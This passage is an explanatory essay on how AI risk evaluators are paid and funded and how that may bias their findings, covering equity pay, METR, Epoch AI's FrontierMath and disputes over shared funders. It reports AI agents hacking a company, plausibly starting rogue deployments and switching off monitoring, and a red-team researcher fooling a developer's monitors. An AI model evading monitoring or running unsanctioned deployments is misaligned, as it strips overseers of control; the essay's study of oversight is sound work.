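She now wants to warn the public about a model. If the company dismisses her, she loses the $3.6 million and three years of salary. Suppose that after three months she finds a job paying $900,000 a year, the same as her original package. She would then earn about $2.5 million over the three years instead of $4.5 million, so dismissal would cost her about $2 million. If she puts the chance of dismissal at one in four, her expected loss from giving the warning is about $500,000.

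A colleague who earns $900,000 a year entirely in cash would lose only the three months of pay, or $225,000. At the same risk of dismissal, her expected loss is about $56,000. The first researcher stands to lose more because that researcher's unvested shares have risen in value and no new employer will replace the gain.

The first researcher may lose money even if she keeps her job. If her warning delays the release and the share price falls by 5 percent, her vested and unvested shares together lose $240,000. An agreement like OpenAI's would also have put her vested $1.2 million at risk. A vesting date also gives her a reason to delay her warning. If Coxon had waited two more months, he would have kept some Anthropic shares, but two months would be too late to warn about a model due for release next week.

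### Paying risk evaluators in cash

Some people concerned about AI safety have proposed that companies pay only cash to risk evaluators, the staff who judge whether a model is safe to build or release. These staff usually receive much of their pay in shares, which gives them a financial stake in each release.

One objection to the proposal is its expense. A participant in an online debate about it estimated that mid-level researchers at large AI companies earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. Replacing that equity with cash for a thousand such researchers would cost roughly $600 million a year. But few of a company's staff evaluate risks. Doing the same for 50 evaluators would cost about $30 million a year, which a leading developer could easily afford.

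Another objection to paying evaluators in cash is that equity makes their warnings more convincing. An evaluator who raises an alarm that will cost her $2 million presumably means it. Colleagues may also trust her more if she is paid as they are and so shares their interests. Supporters of cash reply that a company with sound rules would act on her estimate of the risk, whatever it cost her to give it. The person who raised the objection agreed, but doubted that companies have such rules. This person still favoured cash on balance, because equity might distort an evaluator's judgement before she raised an alarm.

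The costly signal also deters some useful warnings. If only evaluators willing to lose $2 million speak up, their warnings will be believable but rare. An evaluator who is 60 percent sure that a model is dangerous may keep quiet, even though a board would want to hear from her.

If evaluators were paid in cash, their colleagues would still own shares. If a warning lowered the share price by 5 percent, a thousand colleagues holding $4.8 million in shares each would together lose $240 million, and the evaluator would still have to work with them. The executives who decide whether to act on her report would lose money too. Some participants in the debate therefore wanted to extend cash pay to all technical and policy staff. That would cost far more, and companies would have to decide how to treat people who move between evaluation and other work.

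Others suggested rewards that depend on the outcome. A company could issue shares that pay only if AI turns out to be safe and greatly benefits the world, though somebody would have to judge whether it had. The company could also pay evaluators nothing until their evaluations proved correct, and then award them a very large prize. Competent people without savings could not afford to take such a job, and those who took it might depend on someone else's money in the meantime.

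An evaluator paid in cash would still have reasons to please the company. She might fear losing her salary, hope for promotion or, like Coxon, own shares in a developer she used to work for. In Moore and colleagues' study, advisers favoured their own side even when they earned a fixed fee. But cash would remove the part of her financial interest that grows with every successful release, even where nobody can observe how carefully she tested the model.

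## How outside evaluators of AI are funded and treated

Outside evaluators do not usually hold shares in the developers they check, but they still need funding and access to the developer's systems. How well they can withstand pressure depends partly on how many evaluators there are and whether they all rely on the same few sources.

### How much testing outsiders do

Developers usually publish a *system card* describing how they tested a new model. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examined 75 public system cards. It traced each of the 519 evaluations cited in the cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68 percent of the evaluations themselves. Outsiders ran the other 166 or so, roughly two per card.

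The same few outside evaluators appear in several developers' model cards, and some receive money from a developer they help evaluate. Much of the funding comes from a small set of foundations, companies and governments. The funding is significantly more concentrated than it would be if funders and recipients were paired at random.

Developers write the system cards, so the count leaves out any outside test that a developer chose not to mention. It also gives a quick test the same weight as a month of work. The funding data cover only what evaluators and funders disclose. If outside evaluators disclosed $60 million of income, $40 million of it from one foundation, and received another $40 million that they did not disclose, the foundation's share would appear to be 67 percent but could be anything from 40 to 80 percent. Undisclosed money from a developer would matter more, because an evaluator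 that looked independent would be working for the company it was checking.

Outsiders do more of the evaluation on some other subjects, such as bias, privacy and environmental costs. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 release reports from developers and 248 outside sources on such subjects, and found the developers' reporting sparse and often superficial. Outsiders can study many of these effects once a product is on sale, but a test for dangerous abilities is most useful before release, when only the developer can grant access.

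Evaluators that look separate also have ties to one another. The UK's AI Security Institute helps fund METR. Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI and builds tests for it, has worked with METR and advised the British department that runs the institute. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found the same names recurring on the boards and staff lists of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that wants developers to rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. A METR board member had been a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. The head of a third organisation, Guidelight, had worked for OpenAI and for Longview Philanthropy, which also helps fund METR.

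Ties among evaluators can make them harder to capture. In the network game described earlier, a payer needed to buy only one of five evaluators when each knew only their neighbours, but three when all five knew one another. Evaluators who talk can also compare the terms a developer offers them. But if they all share a funder, that funder is also a single payer and could influence several of them at once.

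### Where evaluators get their money

METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it takes no compensation for its risk assessments. Most of its income comes from donations, and a small part comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. In 2024 it received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, which brings donors together, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In August 2026 METR announced around $71 million in commitments from the previous six months. Losing a $1 million audit fee would make little difference to an organisation with that much money.

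METR has also become stricter about donations from AI developers' employees. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote that METR was open to these donations as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and the donations made up less than half of its funding. She listed this among the reasons why METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR now refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Its policy on other conflicts of interest is to reduce them where possible and disclose the rest in its reports.

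Developers still give METR access to models and large numbers of free tokens, the units they use to measure usage. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. If a developer stopped supplying tokens, METR could buy them with donations, but it could not buy access to unreleased models. METR's list of its risk assessments up to September 2026 has 22 entries, 19 of them partnerships with developers. The three done without company involvement all dealt with the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download.

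METR also competes with the developers for staff. Barnes wrote that rising pay at developers makes it expensive for METR to hire the researchers it needs, who might otherwise work there. Some researchers do move from developers to METR. Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* names one who had just arrived from Anthropic and another who came from Google DeepMind. They bring knowledge METR needs, but evaluators with these skills also know that a developer would pay them more.

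Other evaluators have different sources of income. The AI Security Institute is part of the British government, so it doesn't need developers' money, but no British law obliges developers to give it their unreleased models. Irregular, a private company that tests models' hacking abilities, announced $80 million from investors in 2025. The developers whose models it tests are its customers, so investors who expect growth have a reason to want them kept happy. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, negotiates access with each developer. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* says that Apollo, METR and Transluce "survive on whatever access they can negotiate".

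Anthropic's own standard, set out in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR appears to meet the financial part. The operational part is harder for any evaluator to meet, because nobody can examine Anthropic's internal systems without its permission.

Outside evaluators can also depend on a company's consent when they investigate an accident. METR helped to investigate how OpenAI's agents came to hack the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They wanted a federal body that could compel companies to provide documents and testimony.

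### What METR can publish

METR has gained more control over publication as its work has grown.

| METR's work | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Early tests of GPT-4 and Claude, published in 2023 | Too little for a proper evaluation | No right to disclose findings outside the companies |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | The most capable internal models and some confidential information | Companies could withhold their own non-public evidence but could not edit the report |
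| Team with employee-like access at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Similar to an employee's | METR will publish the results of its risk assessments |

The first row comes from *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, in which METR asked people not to say it had audited either model. METR had no responsibility to report a danger to anyone outside the companies, and nobody formally expected its work to affect their release decisions.

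The Frontier Risk Report was a much more serious test of what companies would allow. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their best internal models, including the models' written reasoning, to judge whether AI agents might act against the companies running them. METR produced a private report for each company and a public one of more than 300 pages covering all four, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped it negotiate the agreements. METR said in its announcement, reproduced in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, that the companies could decide which non-public evidence it disclosed but "had no editorial control".

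These terms let a company withhold facts but not change METR's conclusions. Suppose METR had learned from confidential records that an agent switched off a monitoring system, and the company refused to let METR disclose this. METR could still have written that the monitoring was weak, but readers would have had to trust that claim without seeing the evidence. Readers also can't tell how often a company refused. METR could publish the number of refusals in future reports without revealing what the companies withheld.

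The conclusions were unflattering. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for donors, says that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small *rogue deployment*, meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It says they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, but METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

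*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most outside evaluators have had no access to a developer's live internal systems, which makes it hard for them to judge its safeguards. METR reported that one of its researchers, who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI, disabled or fooled the company's monitoring systems with modest effort. METR added that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. A real AI would find it harder than the researcher did to hide its planning, because current models have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks.

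The companies had more influence over what METR learned. Some of the report's examples of agents misbehaving were incidents that the companies had described to METR in private. METR also counted "noteworthy absences of evidence" as a sign of safety. For instance, it knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power outside artificial tests. If a company knew of such a case and kept it from METR, the report would be too reassuring even though METR had written it honestly.

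Companies could also decline to take part. xAI, which has given METR access and tokens for other evaluations, was not among the four participants. Combining the companies in one public report may have made those four more willing to join, since general criticism of "AI companies" embarrasses each of them less. A combined report also makes it harder for a customer or regulator to tell which company has the problem.

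### Who paid for FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems written by mathematicians. Epoch kept most of the problems secret so that AI models could not learn the answers from the internet. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25 percent of them. Earlier models had solved less than 2 percent.

That day Epoch also revealed that OpenAI had supported the benchmark's creation. Feedbagel's *Epoch AI criticized for delayed disclosure of OpenAI funding for FrontierMath benchmark*, a summary of the news coverage, records the complaints of impropriety that followed. Anyone listing Epoch's funders a month earlier would have missed OpenAI's payment for the benchmark, which mattered more to it than any other.

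A contractor for Epoch who posts as Meemi wrote that many of the contributing mathematicians learned of OpenAI's role only when it became public. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, said that six mathematicians who had contributed significantly told her they had not known OpenAI would have access that other companies lacked. She said most of them were unsure whether they would have taken part if they had known.

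Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, answered that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He said Epoch should have made openness with its contributors a condition of the deal. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and had promised verbally not to train its models on them.

A verbal promise like this is hard to check, because nobody outside OpenAI can see what it trains on. Epoch therefore also planned a *holdout set* of problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Suppose a model solves 25 percent of the problems OpenAI has seen but only 5 of 50 equally hard ones in the holdout set. If its real ability were 25 percent, it would solve 5 or fewer less than 1 percent of the time, so training on the answers would be a likely explanation. A smaller gap would be less clear, because a model with a true score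 of 25 percent could easily solve only 10 of the 50.

Epoch's lead mathematician thought OpenAI's score was probably legitimate but would not vouch for it until Epoch had run its own test. In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3, which solved about 10 percent of the problems, and Epoch published this figure even though it was much lower than the one its client had advertised. The gap did not prove that OpenAI had misreported its result. The released model was different from the one announced in December, and Epoch suggested that OpenAI may have used more computing power or a different selection of problems.

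Epoch AI still works for OpenAI. Its *Funders* page lists two projects for the company in 2026, an audit of FrontierMath's data and a program for checking answers to unsolved problems. It also lists work for Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Epoch now promises to disclose research sponsorship and agreements that give companies access to data. When choosing partners, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence over what it publishes. These commitments address the secrecy that angered the mathematicians, but some of the companies whose models Epoch tests are still its customers.

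Epoch also invests some of its reserves in AI and semiconductor shares, as part of a diversified portfolio. It argues that any gains will give it more to spend when its work matters most. The shares also give it a small stake in the industry's success, but they are spread over many companies, so it has little financial reason to favour one developer's model over another's.

### The dispute over shared funders

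In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named METR as an example of the outside evaluators he wanted inside AI companies. Critics replied that METR was too close to Anthropic. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) identifies David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, as one of these critics.

Bass (2026) made the most detailed financial charge in a post on X. He claimed that Good Ventures, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, holds more than $7.7 billion in Anthropic shares and funds most of the organisations around METR. He described METR as "on Anthropic's payroll" because, he argued, many of its funders would fail if Anthropic did. Some steps in this argument are much stronger than others.

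| Link | Evidence | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures holds over $7.7 billion in Anthropic shares | Bass's own figures | Needs confirmation from the foundation's accounts |
| Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, which recommends grants | *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* | Strong |
| Coefficient Giving funds Epoch AI | Epoch AI lists about $47.8 million since 2022 | Strong |
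| Coefficient Giving funds METR | METR's page does not name it as a donor | Weak for METR's present income |
| Jaan Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor, helps to fund evaluators | Epoch AI lists $600,000 from him, and METR lists gifts recommended by a fund he backs | Strong, though METR does not state the amounts |

*AI Safety Funder Bulletin* calls Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, by far the biggest funder in AI safety. The charge of depending on Coefficient Giving fits Epoch much better than METR. About 96 percent of the donations to Epoch with a stated amount came from Coefficient Giving, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The list of donations leaves out smaller gifts, and Epoch does not say how much it earns from commercial work.

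METR's link to Coefficient Giving is looser. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an article that criticises the field's reliance on a few donors, says the organisation METR grew out of received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, and that METR then deliberately looked for money elsewhere. But METR also receives money from pooled funds, including Longview Philanthropy's, and METR's page doesn't say who paid into them. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists funding among the subjects its secrecy rules cover. Outsiders therefore can't rule out every indirect link, though this doesn't mean METR is hiding a donor.

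METR's rules exclude money from AI companies and their employees, but METR does not say that they exclude money from investors, who may have more to gain from a favourable report than junior employees do. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. He also backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and METR has received donations on the fund's recommendation.

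If Bass's figure is right, a critical report that cut Anthropic's value by 1 percent would cost Good Ventures $77 million, slightly more than METR raised in six months. That gives the foundation a motive to discourage such reports. But it exists to give its money away, and it funds work on AI safety because its founders think AI may be dangerous, so they might welcome a warning even if it lowered the value of their shares.

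Bass also argues that the same money rewards evaluators for exaggerating the dangers of AI, because fear attracts donations and regulation. This makes his theory hard to test, since an alarming report and a reassuring one would both seem to confirm it. Both pressures may be real, and they would push METR in opposite directions. To make the theory testable, he would need to say in advance which pressure should be stronger for a particular model.

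Personal ties are better documented. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes this disclosure and argues that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw, since an accountant could not audit someone she had lived with or dated. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives them.

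The funders accept part of the criticism. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Coefficient Giving acknowledged how concentrated the field's funding was in a post titled "AI safety and security need more funders". Open Philanthropy barred its staff from trading the shares of companies on a restricted list, but Bass's complaint is about the donors' own shares. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* for better evaluations also offered money to improve outsiders' access to models, which a funder trying to shield a developer from scrutiny would be unlikely to do.

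### Whether any findings changed

All of this is evidence that evaluators depend on developers and on one another's funders, but it doesn't show that the dependence has altered a finding. Evidence of that might be a draft that an evaluator softened after a donor called, or a test that it dropped because a developer objected. No such case appears to have come to light for METR or Epoch AI. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* looked for signs that Karnofsky's job at Anthropic had influenced Coefficient Giving's grants and found none. The article warrants some caution, since it gives $336 million both as the funder's spending on AI safety since 2017 and as its spending on all causes since 2011.

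Some findings, such as Epoch's figure for o3, went against the interests of the people paying or granting access. SaferAI, which scores developers on their safety practices, receives most of its money from Tallinn and has an Anthropic researcher on its advisory board, but it lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. Anthropic still ranked first, which could reflect bias, better safety practices or both. METR exposed weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring systems in March 2026, and in October a METR staff member and a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI.

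These examples show that evaluators can criticise a developer and keep working with it. They are weaker evidence that a developer would keep working with evaluators whose findings stopped a launch. A company may be glad to learn of a flaw in its monitoring, since it can fix the flaw and take credit for inviting the test.

Dependence could also affect which evaluators exist, even if it doesn't change what they write. A dominant funder can choose people who share its outlook, and they will then honestly report what they believe, just as the AI company in Kovarik's essay hires only people who are already unworried. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* quotes the founder of Coordinal Research, a safety project that Coefficient Giving declined to fund, who described the field as having "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". That rejection is weak evidence of such selection, because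 most funders turn down most applicants.

An evaluator can also lose income for innocent reasons. Redwood reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* could not establish whether a donor had decided to stop or a grant had ended as planned. Charities often record a multi-year grant in the year they receive it, which would also make revenue drop the following year. Redwood survived on its savings, but an evaluator with smaller reserves might have had to please the next donor quickly.

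METR could adapt its secrecy rules to test for favouritism. It already uses codenames for unreleased models and tells only the researchers directly involved which developer they are working with. It could give the same test results to two groups of colleagues, telling only one group which developer made the model. If the informed group were consistently gentler with Anthropic than with other developers, and the other group were not, knowing the developer would be the likely reason. Removing every clue might be difficult, since people who study these models all day can often recognise one by its prose.
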